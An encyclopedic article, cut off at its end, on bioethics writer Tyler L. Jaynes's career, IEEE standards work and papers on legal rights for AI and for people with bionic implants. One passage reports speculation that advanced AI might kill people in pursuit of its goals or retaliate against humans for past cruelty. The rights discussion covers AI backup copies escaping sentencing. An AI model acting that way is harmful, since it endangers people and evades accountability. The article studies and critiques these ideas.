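# Tyler L. Jaynes: career and writings on legal personhood for artificial intelligence

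## Education, standards work and publications

Tyler L. Jaynes is an American writer on bioethics and technology law. They write mainly about the legal standing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and of people whose bodies technology has altered. They studied philosophy at Utah Valley University and have volunteered for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards. In their best-known work, a 2019 article in the journal *AI & Society*, Jaynes proposes legal rights for AI systems that become citizens. Their later papers address the same concern in medicine, and a short comment from 2024 discusses laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah.

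Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law. Both humans and companies have it. A haulage firm, for example, can own its lorries, sign a lease, sue a customer who does not pay and answer in court for a crash. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman explains that legal systems extend personhood beyond humans for instrumental reasons, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and for reasons based on the moral worth or autonomy of the entity itself. The haulage firm has its status for instrumental reasons. Citizenship, or membership of a state with civic rights and duties, is narrower than legal personhood. The firm cannot vote, stand for office or sit on a jury. In *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence* (2019), Jaynes treats citizenship as something only humans have held, since it presupposes civil duties and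 protections.

### Degrees and affiliations

The fullest account of Jaynes's career is a five-page CV they wrote, which was on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, in April 2024. It gives precise dates and includes an unfinished degree that a more self-serving author might have left out. Still, it is self-reported, and "Present" beside a post can mean no later than spring 2024. Other records allow some checking. The CV, the 2019 article and two papers from 2021 all carry the same ORCID identifier, a permanent number that a registry issues to each researcher, so there is little doubt that one person wrote all of them.

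Jaynes's CV lists two completed degrees, both from Utah Valley University. Jaynes received an Associate of Science in university studies in May 2014, alongside a high-school diploma, and a Bachelor of Science in philosophy with a minor in ethics on 4 May 2018. Their bachelor's studies focused on bioethics, medical ethics and technology ethics, and included an internship at the university's Center for the Study of Ethics. The CV also lists an online Master of Science in bioethics at the Alden March Bioethics Institute, part of Albany Medical College in New York State, marked "Not completed". Jaynes expected to receive a Master of Legal Studies from the University of Utah on 20 August 2024.

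In the declaration of interests at the end of *The legal ambiguity of advanced assistive bionic prosthetics*, Jaynes states that they were a student on Albany's master's programme and that neither the institute nor the programme employed them directly. Readers of the 2021 papers could easily assume from the affiliations that Jaynes was on Albany's staff. The prosthetics paper lists both Albany and the philosophy department at Utah Valley, and *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus* (2021) lists only Albany Medical College. Affiliation lines generally come from authors and do not distinguish professors from distance-learning students.

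The Utah Valley affiliation has the same weakness. The 2019 article lists it, but *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 15 October 2018, five months after Jaynes graduated, and the CV lists no staff post at the university.

Jaynes's CV gives no start or end date for the Albany programme, so how long they studied there is uncertain. In January 2021, the IEEE Nanotechnology Council's *Presidential Appointments in 2021* (2021) introduced them as a consultant in medical ethics and bioethics who was working on the Albany master's. Draft minutes of a January 2022 committee meeting (IEEE Nanotechnology Council, 2023) still list Albany beside Jaynes's name, though such entries can easily be out of date. "Albany bioethicist" is misleading without explanation, because Jaynes studied bioethics there remotely and had not finished the degree by April 2024. The description "consultant" is harder to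 check, because the CV has no section for paid employment and the Council named no clients.

The Master of Legal Studies at the University of Utah's S.J. Quinney College of Law is a three-semester, 30-credit programme designed for people in other professions who need to work with law and regulation. It does not qualify graduates to sit the bar exam or practise as attorneys, but it meets the educational requirement for a Licensed Paralegal Practitioner, who holds a limited licence to practise law in Utah.

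It is unconfirmed whether Jaynes received the degree. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, added an entry for Jaynes's *Personhood for artificial intelligence?* (2024) on 5 July 2024, about six weeks before the expected graduation. The author profile beside the entry lists "University of Utah", an affiliation that either a student or a graduate could use. Jaynes's activities in 2025 and 2026 are also unclear.

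Jaynes is a "legal scholar" only in the loose sense that they write about law and argue from cases and statutes. The CV shows no Juris Doctor, the professional degree that American lawyers take, and Jaynes held a bachelor's degree only in philosophy when they published the papers on AI personhood between 2019 and 2022. In 2021 Jaynes more modestly placed their own work "between non-medical bioethics and non-practical technoethical musings", which seems about right. Because Jaynes has no professional standing in law, the legal claims in the papers have to rest on the authorities they cite.

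### From brain imaging to AI rights

The talks listed in Jaynes's CV suggest how a philosophy undergraduate arrived at AI personhood, although the titles reveal only their topics. Jaynes gave the first in March 2017, at a world conference on bioethics in Limassol, Cyprus, on how anime could stimulate research with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. That September, in Flint, Michigan, they proposed nanotechnology as a way to overcome the limitations of fMRI. They repeated the talk in October at the Asian Bioethics Conference in Seoul, where it won an award for oral presentation.

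Jaynes spent much of the rest of 2017 on science fiction and popular media. They spoke in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on using media to develop an "anticipatory" bioethics, presented a poster on the same subject in Seoul, and presented on it again in El Jadida, Morocco, in November. Their only talk that year on a different subject was a joint presentation at Utah Valley on end-of-life care and euthanasia. Jaynes remained interested in the ethical study of medical technologies that do not yet exist, often through invented cases, and by 2021 they were calling it speculative bioethics.

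In 2018 Jaynes turned to the subject of rights. On 17 April they spoke at a student ethics symposium at Utah Valley on energy as a foundation for "absolutely universal" rights. On 11 May, a week after graduating, they presented the idea at a Chicago workshop on AI and neurotechnology, applying it to "artificial and biological beings". Two weeks later, at a national bioethics congress in Lisbon, they surveyed the debate over rights for AI from the 1990s onwards. The organisers sponsored that talk at the request of their president, Rui Nunes.

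The titles and their order suggest that Jaynes started with a general theory of who can have rights and then extended it to AI. The Lisbon survey may then have supplied the literature for the article that *AI & Society* received in October. The journal accepted it on 14 June 2019 and published it online on 25 June. Jaynes again used energy as a basis for rights in a 2021 essay.

Jaynes's CV lists no talks between Lisbon and January 2021, when they defended speculative bioethics at a virtual conference on public health. That year they also spoke on algorithmic personhood and gave one of several keynotes on a panel about human rights in smart cities. In November 2022 they spoke on "bio-virtual ethics" in Okayama, Japan. Their other talks in 2022 and 2023 were about technical standards for quantum computing, a subject that came out of their work at IEEE. In 2023 the IEEE Computer Society gave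 Jaynes a minor grant for a workshop on quantum technologies, and the Royal Society in London gave them a bursary to attend a two-day summit on neural interfaces.

### Unpaid work at IEEE

Jaynes joined IEEE in 2019 and by early 2022 held three volunteer posts there. Jaynes estimates spending about ten hours a week on each of the first two and five on the third, for a total of about 25.

Jaynes became secretary of the P2863 working group in August 2020. The group was writing a recommended practice, which advises organisations on how to govern their use and development of AI. Jaynes arranged meetings, drafted agendas and minutes, kept the roster of voting members and contributed to the text. IEEE (2026) approved the document on 4 June 2026 as IEEE 2863-2026. It offers principles for an organisation's governing body to consider, processes for putting them into effect, and case studies that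 include conflicts between principles. IEEE names the law professor Gary Marchant as chair of the group but does not name a secretary. Whether or not Jaynes still held the post at the end, it has probably lapsed, since the group has no other active project.

The second post, from November 2020, was chair of the Standards Committee of the IEEE Nanotechnology Council. IEEE's board set up the Council in 2002 to coordinate nanotechnology work across the association, and its members are 22 IEEE societies. According to the Council's *Nanotechnology Council Standards Committee (NTC/SC)* page, the committee is a focal point for cooperation on the theory, design and applications of nanotechnology. The chair leads meetings about possible new standards, helps people submit proposals to IEEE and handles the renewal or withdrawal of old standards. The chair also sits on the Council's administrative committee,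 without a vote.

This is the best documented of Jaynes's posts. The Council announced the appointment in January 2021. Jaynes is also listed as committee chair on the project form for IEEE's *Standard for Programmable Quantum Simulator* (2022), which IEEE approved on 23 February 2022, and wrote *Bringing New Voices to Nanotechnology Standards Development* as chair to recruit new members. It is unclear whether they still hold the post. The IEEE Nanotechnology Council's *Officers* (2026) page, dated 19 January 2026, lists the president, vice-presidents and secretary but not committee chairs, so Jaynes's absence from it does not show whether they have left.

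In February 2022 Jaynes also became vice-chair of P7030, the group drafting IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Assessment of Extended Reality (XR) Technologies*. Extended reality covers virtual reality, augmented reality and related technologies, and the document is to provide common definitions and a method for assessing the ethics of such products. The vice-chair runs meetings when the chair is absent or steps aside to join the technical discussion. The project was still active in June 2026 with Monique Morrow as chair, but IEEE's project page does not name a vice-chair. The latest evidence of Jaynes's service in this post, too, is their own CV.

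In the three posts, Jaynes did several years of administrative work on technology standards and had some influence over drafts. The posts are not evidence that the three bodies support Jaynes's views on AI personhood. None of the bodies has the legal status of AI systems in its remit, and Jaynes said in the prosthetics paper that the opinions in it were their own and not those of IEEE or the P2863 group.

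### Publications

Jaynes lists ten published pieces in the CV, and the 2024 comment brings the total to eleven. The years below are those of the journal issue or book, and the online publication date is also given where it was earlier.

| Year | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (online 2019) | *AI & Society* | Legal rights and citizenship for AI systems |
| 2021 (online 2020) | *AI & Society* | Addendum to the 2019 article |
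| 2021 | *Clinical Ethics* | Bionic limbs and the legal status of their users |
| 2021 | *AI and Ethics* | Legal treatment of genetically or technologically altered humans |
| 2021 | *J* | Algorithmic personhood, with energy as a basis for equality |
| 2021 | Chapter in *Loneliness and the Crisis of Work* | Labour markets under advanced AI |
| 2022 | *AI & Society* | Human ownership of AI systems |
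| 2022 | *Journal of Clinical Medicine* | Theoretical uses of nanomedicine in anaesthesia and recovery from surgery |
| 2023 (2022 issue) | *Baltic Journal of Legal and Social Sciences* | Autonomous military AI and Russia's war against Ukraine |
| 2023 | Chapter in *Socially Good AI* | AI and sustainable development in mountain communities |
| 2024 | *AI & Society* | Comment on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah |

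Half of the ten pieces in the CV are dated 2021, which puts them in or near the Albany period. *AI & Society* published four of the eleven, and Jaynes has also reviewed manuscripts for that journal. Most of the venues cover ethics, technology studies or medicine. The only law journal is the Baltic one, where Jaynes wrote with four co-authors, Oleksii Kostenko, Dmytro Zhuravlov, Oleksii Dniprov and Yana Usenko.

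Eight of the ten pieces in the CV have no co-author. One of the two exceptions is the chapter on mountain communities, which Jaynes wrote with Baktybek Abdrisaev and the bioethicist and lawyer Linda MacDonald Glenn. Jaynes's side interest in mountain communities dates back to at least December 2019, when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gave Jaynes a certificate at an International Mountain Day event in Orem. The nanomedicine article returns to the nanotechnology of the 2017 talks. In April 2024 Jaynes was also co-editing a collection on the use and regulation of extended reality for CRC Press, which the CV lists as forthcoming.

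## The 2019 argument for rights and citizenship

In their best-known article, Jaynes assumes that states around the world will grant citizenship to AI systems and asks what rights those systems would then need, spending little time on whether states should grant it. Jaynes describes the resulting set of rights as incomplete but usable by lawmakers as a starting point. Jaynes wants to protect what they call non-biological intelligence, meaning computer-based or non-terrestrial intelligence. In footnotes they extend the term to people with bionically enhanced bodies, but most of the argument concerns AI systems at least as intelligent as humans.

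### Sophia's citizenship

The assumption has one precedent in Sophia, a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built in 2015. On 25 October 2017, Sophia appeared on a panel at an investment conference in Riyadh, where the moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, told it that Saudi Arabia had made it a citizen. The setting was promotional, and Robotics Law Journal's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017) explains the commercial background. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund hosted the conference and was one of the main backers of NEOM, a planned $500 billion business zone announced there the day before as an investment opportunity. Robotics was to be a big feature of the zone.

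Saudi Arabia's Culture and Information Ministry confirmed the robot Sophia's citizenship but did not reply when DW asked what benefits came with it, according to the broadcaster's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017). Saudi social media users pointed out that Sophia had appeared without the male guardian and hijab that the kingdom required of women. Migrant labourers could rarely become citizens.

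Jaynes recognizes that Sophia's citizenship is a weak precedent. They concede in a footnote that Saudi Arabia had not adequately addressed what protections Sophia has, if any, and they leave open how an AI system could become a citizen of a country without a monarchy. The article is meant to address this gap, because if a state can grant citizenship in name only, someone has to work out what should come with it. But Sophia's citizenship was a publicity event, which is poor evidence that other states will follow.

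### Needs in place of consciousness

Jaynes calls consciousness a "capricious" standard for deciding who counts in law and rejects it on practical grounds. Each person's conscious experience is particular to them, humans can hardly imagine how other animals perceive the world, and a fixed definition of consciousness for machines is effectively out of reach. Many people would start with consciousness because nothing can feel good or bad to a system without experiences, so it is hard to see what its rights would protect.

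Jaynes is also sceptical of the Turing Test, the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that an examiner question a human and a machine and try to tell them apart. The examiner knows from the start that one of the two is a machine and may expect it to fail on questions about emotion, which some humans would also answer badly. Jaynes would rather put the machine in constant contact with many different people, perhaps as a university lecturer or shop assistant. They admit that filming these encounters would require signed waivers, which would defeat the purpose.

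Jaynes turns instead to what AI systems need to run. Computers need electricity as humans need food, and repairs as humans need surgery. They also need cooling and shelter from dust and water. Jaynes offers the comparison to make AI systems more relatable, and it may do that, but it is a weak basis for rights. A freezer also needs electricity, repairs and a dry room, but nobody concludes that it has a stake in getting them. Food matters to people partly because hunger hurts and they want to go on living, but Jaynes has set aside such facts about inner life.

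Near the end of the article, Jaynes returns to the subject of consciousness, calling for an international charter of rights and warning that existing law will be unable to accommodate advanced AI "when it has been determined to possess consciousness". Nobody can make that determination if consciousness in a machine cannot be defined. Jaynes may only mean that proof of consciousness would force the law to change, and that some protections should come earlier on other grounds. That reading is consistent with the rest of the article, but the case for earlier protections would then depend entirely on those other grounds.

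### Stone's criteria

Jaynes takes their definition of a rights-holder from the law professor Christopher Stone, who proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers in 1972. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone starts with the minimum condition that some public authority must be prepared to review actions that conflict with the supposed right. He then adds three criteria, which Jaynes lists together with the minimum condition. The thing can bring legal actions at its own behest, the court must take injury to it into account, and any relief must benefit it.

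To explain what difference rights make, Stone imagines two societies that allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a person who has beaten his slave and collect damages for the slave's reduced market value. In the other, the slave can sue and recover damages for his own pain and suffering. Both societies discourage beatings, but the slave holds rights only in the second. Stone then applies the distinction to a polluted stream. If a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream but only $3,000 to the landowners who sue, it may prefer to pay them and keep polluting, and none of the money goes towards restocking the fish.

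Jaynes argues that advanced AI systems meet all four criteria. A citizen deprived of a right could argue for it in court. Judges might be slow to see how an AI system can suffer injury, but Jaynes thinks they would see it sooner if they equated the system with the child of a plantation slave. For relief, Jaynes considers it enough that the system can recognise the damage.

Jaynes misuses Stone's criteria, which describe how a legal system treats a thing. A stream that failed them in 1972 could pass as soon as a legislature changed the law, even if the stream stayed the same. An AI citizen passes mainly because Jaynes has already assumed that it is a citizen with access to the courts. The criteria cannot show that an AI system without rights ought to have them. Jaynes also adds the requirement that a system recognise damage to itself. Although a stream can benefit from dredging without recognising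 anything, a system that meets this requirement needs something close to the awareness that Jaynes wanted to avoid testing for.

Stone's article also offers less support for computer rights than Jaynes suggests. Jaynes writes that Stone said computers could have rights once society was ready to address the matter. In the footnote Jaynes cites, Stone limits his article to natural objects and trusts readers to see where the analysis might help with animals, "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

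Jaynes offers better support for the comparison with slavery by drawing on Stone. Stone recalls American courts that treated the exclusion of Black people, Chinese people and women as a fact of nature, and observes that every proposal to extend rights is bound to sound "odd or frightening or laughable". That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that AI rights are absurd, but it does not show that anyone is wronging an AI system. Slaves in both of Stone's societies feel the same pain, though the law in the first does not count it. Jaynes, by contrast, writes that machines cannot feel as humans do and that their emotional needs are unknown. The comparison assumes that AI systems have interests the law is ignoring, and Jaynes never establishes that they do.

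### Code that no human can claim

Stone's history also includes companies and ships, which have legal standing but no feelings. Jaynes makes a similarly instrumental argument about liability, and it is more promising.

The argument starts with self-learning systems, which change their code or functions as they run. After enough changes, the original programmer may be unable to tell which parts of the code came from their instructions. If the system then causes harm, a court may struggle to connect the damage to a human who can pay for it. Jaynes proposes that code nobody can trace to the programmer should belong to the system, and that courts could use it to infer what the system intended. Jaynes adds that without this recognition it would be almost impossible to charge a developer with negligence.

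In a footnote, Jaynes mentions the alternative of making the owner pay, whoever wrote the code. Jaynes objects that courts would then never examine whether the computer had acted on its own, and that owners might face criminal charges over behaviour they never intended. The worry about criminal charges is fair, since intent often decides guilt, but intent matters less for compensation. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite they didn't intend, and a developer can be negligent in releasing an untested system even if the system wrote the faulty line itself. Jaynes's rule might also reward bad record-keeping, because developers could shift more of the blame to a system by making its code harder to trace.

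Jaynes concludes from this argument that a system should have legal protection if its hardware and software allow it to develop code beyond what its author intended. They developed this idea in their 2020 addendum as computer "will". This threshold does not depend on citizenship, so Jaynes is making two separate cases, one for systems that a state has made citizens and another for any system that can develop code in this way.

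### The eight rights

Jaynes proposes that every non-biological intelligence should have the right to:

1. express itself, which includes writing its own code and holding opinions that count for as much as a human's;
2. life, liberty and the security of its body;
3. own the components it needs, and others that it buys, builds or receives as gifts;
4. recognition as a person before the law, with access to an attorney, protection from having to testify against itself, and indictment by a grand jury;
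5. equal protection under the law, including anti-discrimination law;
6. seek freedom from servitude, whatever patents or copyrights humans hold on the parts that make it intelligent;
7. seek representation in court, by a human or by a legally recognised expert system;
8. protection from arbitrary lawsuits, meaning those that turn on something it cannot competently understand, such as human emotion.

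Jaynes's version of the right to life is narrow. They do not regard cutting a system's power as killing, because its "personality" resumes when the power returns, and they compare the interruption to a person missing a meal. If anyone could find the code that contains the system's sense of self, altering it might count as killing.

Legal personhood comes fourth because Jaynes thinks it follows from the first three rights. Lawyers would usually reverse the order and say that a company can own property because the law already treats it as a person. The fourth right would also give AI systems more than companies have. Stone notes that American corporations cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. To adopt Jaynes's charter, most countries would also have to introduce the grand jury, an American institution.

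The list has little to do with citizenship, even though that is the article's subject. None of the rights covers voting, standing for office or serving on a jury. None of the eight items is a duty either, although Jaynes says in the introduction that they raised citizenship to explore what AI systems might owe society. They acknowledge that the rights specific to citizens remain to be addressed and assume that most would follow international human rights.

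The scope of these rights is also unclear. Jaynes writes each right to cover "all non-biological intelligences", yet says that a modern smartphone or MacBook cannot claim them because Sophia, as the first AI citizen, will inevitably become the baseline. Sophia's abilities do not explain why it should. DW calls its conversation in Riyadh "stilted", though it says the robot can reportedly mimic 62 expressions and, according to its inventor, recognise faces. Jaynes does not show that Sophia develops its own code, so the baseline may fall below their own threshold for protection. A program unlike Sophia, with no face or body, might pass that threshold. Jaynes leaves judges to decide whether a phone or laptop forms part of a larger intelligence, and expects the answer to depend on who owns the device, which is a strange criterion in a charter that includes freedom from bondage.

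### Punishing a system that has a backup

Jaynes raises two practical problems with treating AI systems as persons. The first concerns punishment. Sentencing an AI system to several years of confinement would achieve little if a backup copy on another computer or in the cloud could keep operating.

The court could impose the same sentence on the copy, but Jaynes thinks this would arguably be unconstitutional in the United States. The copy would need its own trial, where the earlier evidence might be unavailable or a new jury might acquit. Alternatively, the law could declare the copy as guilty as the original, which would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Jaynes concludes that current sentencing standards are inadequate and does not propose a replacement.

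Jaynes does not discuss the timing of the backup, which makes a difference. If an AI system embezzles money on Wednesday, a copy from Monday has done nothing and may never have formed the plan, but a copy from Thursday has the same memories and intentions as the offender. It seems unfair to punish Monday's copy for what a related system did, yet sparing Thursday's copy seems to let the culprit escape on a technicality. Jaynes's charter makes the problem harder because its right to life might protect every copy, whereas a court could order them all deleted if AI systems were property.

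### Repaying the developer

The second problem is money. Companies develop AI systems to make a profit, and Jaynes accepts that investors will want their money back with interest. If the system is a person, its developer can no longer simply own it and keep what it produces. Jaynes therefore considers letting the system earn a wage and repay the cost of its development. Jaynes compares this to the contracts under which immigrants to America worked for whoever had paid for their passage, except that an AI system never chose to be developed.

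Using the average pay of someone with at least a bachelor's degree, Jaynes estimates that a system working forty hours a week would earn $2.1 million over thirty years, or $70,000 a year. They say both that repayment could take hundreds of years and that thirty or so might be enough. Which is right depends on the cost of development, for which they give no figure. Thirty years is enough only if the system cost $2.1 million or less. Take $10 million purely as an illustration:

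$10,000,000 ÷ $70,000 per year ≈ 143 years

That assumes every dollar goes to the developer and the debt carries no interest. At any interest rate above 0.7 per cent, the first year's interest would exceed the year's wage and the debt would grow for ever. A system working all 168 hours a week at the same hourly rate would earn $294,000 a year and could clear the debt in 34 years without interest. Jaynes notes that courts would have to decide whether competition law allowed such hours. Either way, a worker that cannot leave until it has paid for its own creation is in a position close to the servitude the sixth right is meant to end.

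The wage figure does not match its source. Jaynes cites InContext's *Earnings of a Lifetime*, in which the economic analyst Michael Thompson assumes a 40-year career and discounts future earnings by 3 per cent a year. Thompson puts lifetime earnings at an average of $1.8 million for people with a bachelor's degree or higher, and at $2.1 million for men with master's degrees in engineering. $70,000 may still be a reasonable guess at a graduate's salary, because discounting lowers the total, and the missing development cost is a much bigger problem.

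### The objection from accountability

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also made unpaid debts central to their 2017 case against AI personhood, which responded to a European Parliament motion that raised the idea of giving robots the status of "electronic persons". They agree that a state could make a robot a legal person, since legal personhood is a useful fiction and lawmakers can grant some of its rights and duties without the rest. In their view, the decision depends on whether granting them serves the purposes of the legal system, which include the material interests of existing persons and any weighty moral rights. Where equally weighty rights conflict, they give priority to humans. They see no moral need to make robots legal persons and think doing so carries a serious risk.

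The risk is that nobody would answer for the harm robots do. People could use a robot to take on legal risks that they would otherwise bear themselves. The three authors compare this to the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and its creditors failed to recover the money from the member states because their contracts were with the Council. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a legal person liable, but they rarely do, and an autonomous robot might have nobody controlling it. A robot could hold money for compensation, but once that ran out its victims would have little recourse, and jailing a machine or getting an apology from it would mean little.

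Jaynes replies in a footnote, calling the argument logically valid but drawing a different lesson from it. The three authors define a legal person as one who can know and exercise their rights and is subject to legal sanctions. Jaynes answers that few humans would hold legal personhood on these terms, especially since people tend to dehumanise their enemies. If the concept is that tenuous, Jaynes suggests, perhaps legal protection should not depend on it.

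This does not answer the objection, because a victim still needs someone to pay, whatever the law calls the robot's status. Jaynes also writes in the main text that legal personhood is arguably necessary for legal protection, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Their closest answer on compensation is that courts could award damages against an AI system because it would have the right to own property, although victims might wait many years for the money. But a system that owes its developer 143 years of wages has nothing to pay victims with. The eighth right would also block some claims for emotional harm before payment became an issue.

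### Views on AI risk

Jaynes sorts predictions about advanced AI into three groups, in which it becomes humanity's aggressor, its ally or a neutral party. Jaynes finds the gloomy account in James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention* the most realistic. In that account, an AI system might kill people without hostility, because it could use their atoms for its programmed goals. Jaynes thinks that limits on research cannot realistically prevent this, since underground organisations would ignore them, and that fear will make the outcome worse by leading people to build amoral systems with no capacity for emotion. Jaynes compares this to the Cold War, in which each side developed technology for fear that the other would get it first.

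Jaynes also worries about retaliation. Superintelligent systems might remember, or look up, how humans had treated earlier ones and conclude that humans should not exist. Jaynes admits that this may be far-fetched. Even a system without emotions could infer from past cruelty that humans were a threat. If humans and AI systems cannot live together, Jaynes suggests separating them, with the machines in remote computer farms or, eventually, around another star.

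In this argument, rights are partly a precaution as well as a matter of justice. But an underground laboratory that ignored a ban on research would presumably ignore a charter of rights too. At best, the charter would restrain companies that already obey the law. Jaynes does direct much of the argument at them, warning that firms driven only by profit will eventually do irreparable harm to society.

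Jaynes wants an ethics committee to prepare the policy, like the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme of the Human Genome Project. The US government's National Human Genome Research Institute committed 5 per cent of its annual research budget to that programme. Researchers were to study ethical problems alongside the basic science and, ideally, find solutions before the new knowledge reached health care. This is the most practical proposal in the article, because it requires no agreement on whether AI systems have interests or should be citizens. Jaynes does not say who would pay for an AI version. In their history of ELSI, Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether science policy in the public interest can exist within a programme funded from the genome institute's own budget. That doubt would be stronger for a committee that depended on AI companies for funding.

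## Bionic limbs, altered genes and the limits of the legal human

The 2019 article dealt only briefly with people whose bodies have been altered by technology. Jaynes made them the main subject of three papers in 2020 and 2021: an addendum to the article, a paper on bionic limbs in *Clinical Ethics* and one on genetic modification in *AI and Ethics*. Patients are a more realistic subject than robot citizens because many people already live with computers in or on their bodies, and all of them are legal persons.

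### Protection by implant

Jaynes (2020) argues in *Citizenship as the exception to the rule* that AI systems could gain legal protection, and perhaps citizenship, without any change in the law if they were surgically implanted in someone who already has both. Jaynes reasons that liberal societies set few limits on how people may alter their own bodies, and that patients who own an implanted system can claim it as part of themselves, so that interfering with it would count as interfering with a person.

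This is true in a limited sense. The law against assault protects a pacemaker while it is in somebody's chest. But the right belongs to the patient, who can ask for a new pacemaker and let the hospital scrap the old one. Ownership even counts against Jaynes's case, because a system that a patient owns is property, and Jaynes wanted AI systems not to be treated as property.

Jaynes is just as worried about the reverse, that people who have merged closely enough with advanced self-learning systems may stop counting as human. They argue that this could happen if society refuses to accept that such systems can perform civic duties. These people could lose human rights protection and be left with a "pseudohuman" status, unless a body such as the United Nations classed them as "nationless persons". The argument is missing a step, because states do not require citizens to prove that they can perform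 civic duties unaided. A person with severe dementia, for example, remains a citizen. Jaynes acknowledges in a footnote that anti-discrimination policy may lead the law to avoid such classifications.

Narrower versions of the worry are easier to believe. Jaynes asks whether employers will prefer labourers with bionic limbs, whether sports bodies can exclude athletes who have them, and what happens to a scholar who qualifies for a work visa only because of an implant.

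Jaynes also fears that a lender could repossess an implant, as lenders do with cars, if the patient broke the terms of the loan. Removing the device could injure or kill the patient. A related question is whether people who test an experimental limb may keep it when the trial ends. Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018), in *Everyday Cyborgs*, point out that modern implants combine a physical object with software, and they ask who should own or control the software. A creditor might be able to disable an implant through its software, without surgery. This danger does not depend on any advance in AI, so it is more urgent than most of what the addendum discusses.

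The remarks on psychology are weaker. Jaynes suggests that someone with an intelligence-enhancing brain implant would resemble a person with Asperger's syndrome, mainly in having difficulty with non-verbal communication. Jaynes cites no study of implant patients, and later in the addendum they say the needs of cybernetically enhanced people are unknown.

Jaynes then imagines people who have uploaded their minds to computers and had children there. The parents remember how emotions felt in a body, but their child has never had a body and seems to think before settling on an emotion. Jaynes asks whether such a child is fully human, because some people would make emotion a condition of legal personhood. Jaynes leaves the question open, and the story could not settle it, since Jaynes decides in advance what the child can feel.

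### The veteran's arm

The addendum also raises the problem that a self-learning limb that predicts its user's movements might start one before the brain's signal to cancel it arrives. In the *Clinical Ethics* paper, Jaynes builds a court case around a similar problem.

Sergeant Güntherson, a retired soldier who lost an arm on patrol, is testing a prosthetic that runs on another company's self-learning system. Mrs Smith, a nurse at a veterans' hospital, says that he tried to grope her during several rehabilitation sessions. He responded with confusion or indignation when she objected. The arm provides no sense of touch and is meant to work without conscious thought after a training period. Jaynes stipulates that the system has no sentience comparable to a human's.

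The court must first decide whether Güntherson intended the contact. The sergeant may have had an unconscious impulse, or the arm may have moved against the sergeant's will. If neither Güntherson nor a malfunction is to blame, Jaynes turns to the manufacturer, who may have made the arm too sensitive, and the programmer, whose code may be too effective. The on-site technicians may also have adjusted the arm beyond its normal settings. If the court still cannot find a human at fault, Jaynes proposes that it ask whether the system is sentient, since the programming has become a "black box" that people know only by its inputs and outputs.

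That last step is hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which the system lacks human-like sentience. It also treats sentience as the default explanation when others fail, but a search for a culprit may fail simply because the records are poor or several small errors combined.

The courts could also deal with the case without identifying a culprit. A criminal court could acquit Güntherson for lack of proof, and Mrs Smith could still seek compensation from the manufacturer for a defective product. Jaynes suggests that only the US Supreme Court could handle some of the case's nuances, but trial courts regularly hear experts disagree about why a machine went wrong.

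The case is more useful for examining the gap between impulse and action. Suppose Güntherson has a passing impulse and suppresses it, but the arm has already moved. People are not normally guilty of things they decided against, and the arm has done roughly what its makers designed it to do. Jaynes says the system can store the thoughts it translates into movement, so its records might show what happened. Jaynes does not discuss whether a court could demand those records, which would seriously intrude on Güntherson's mind.

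Manufacturers also have little control over where people use a prosthetic. Jaynes quotes Andrea Bertolini, who has written on liability for robotic prosthetics, on how a finger that slips may break some eggs if the patient is holding a shopping bag, or injure strangers if the patient is holding a steering wheel. Jaynes adds that someone could hack the limb and stop the patient from moving freely. In the addendum they suggest that programmers attach disclaimers to their code, stating its intended use and the limits of its training data. A disclaimer would do little for Mrs Smith, but it could help a court work out who misused the code.

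### Computer "will"

Jaynes uses the veteran's case to introduce a threshold for basic legal protection. A system would qualify once it showed a "will" of its own, meaning that it acted in ways that diverged from what its makers and user intended. As in 2019, Jaynes avoids making consciousness the test.

Malfunctions also diverge from what everyone intended, but nobody would say a satnav had a will because it directed a driver into a lake. Jaynes recognises that it is hard to tell will from a "glitch" and expects this to become easier as computers improve. They argue that diamond semiconductors would waste less energy on cooling and that brain research would yield ideas for better designs. Those advances might make systems more capable, but a court could not tell from them whether a particular movement was deliberate.

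Jaynes says they cannot speak "from an objective technical stance" about how self-learning systems are structured or how likely they are to reach human-level intelligence. This weakens their prediction that some advanced systems will eventually display will, because that is a technical forecast. A usable test would need more than divergence. Technicians might, for example, block one of the arm's movements and see whether it found another way to the same end. Even then, the arm might only be repeating what its training had rewarded.

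Will is also a strange reason to protect something. In Jaynes's example, the arm would qualify for protection because it had groped a nurse. Will might justify blaming or restraining a system, but protection makes sense only if the system has something to lose.

Jaynes sets a higher bar for full legal personhood, writing in a note in the prosthetics paper that it will make sense only when a system behaves indistinguishably from a human. In the *AI and Ethics* paper, Jaynes adds that tests for biological humanness could be immoral or infringe people's rights, so the law should not use them to exclude a system that passes for human. The two standards are compatible if having a will qualifies a system for basic protection and behaving like a human qualifies it for personhood. But Jaynes does not say what basic protection includes, or whether it covers any of the eight rights from 2019.

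The *AI and Ethics* paper also criticises Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is a widely used textbook. Beauchamp and Childress distinguish "direct" moral objects, which count in their own right, from "indirect" ones, which matter only because of their effects on others. They classify computers as indirect. On their account, a being has moral status only if it has welfare interests that give others obligations towards it.

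Jaynes objects that developers model AI systems on human actions, knowledge and reasoning. But modelling something on a human does not give it interests. Crash-test dummies, for example, are modelled on the human body and have none. As in 2019, Jaynes does not first show that AI systems have interests. Jaynes's complaint that the textbook neglects AI in medical devices is fairer, because doctors and engineers who rely on the book get little help with a growing part of their work.

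### Two workers in an earthquake

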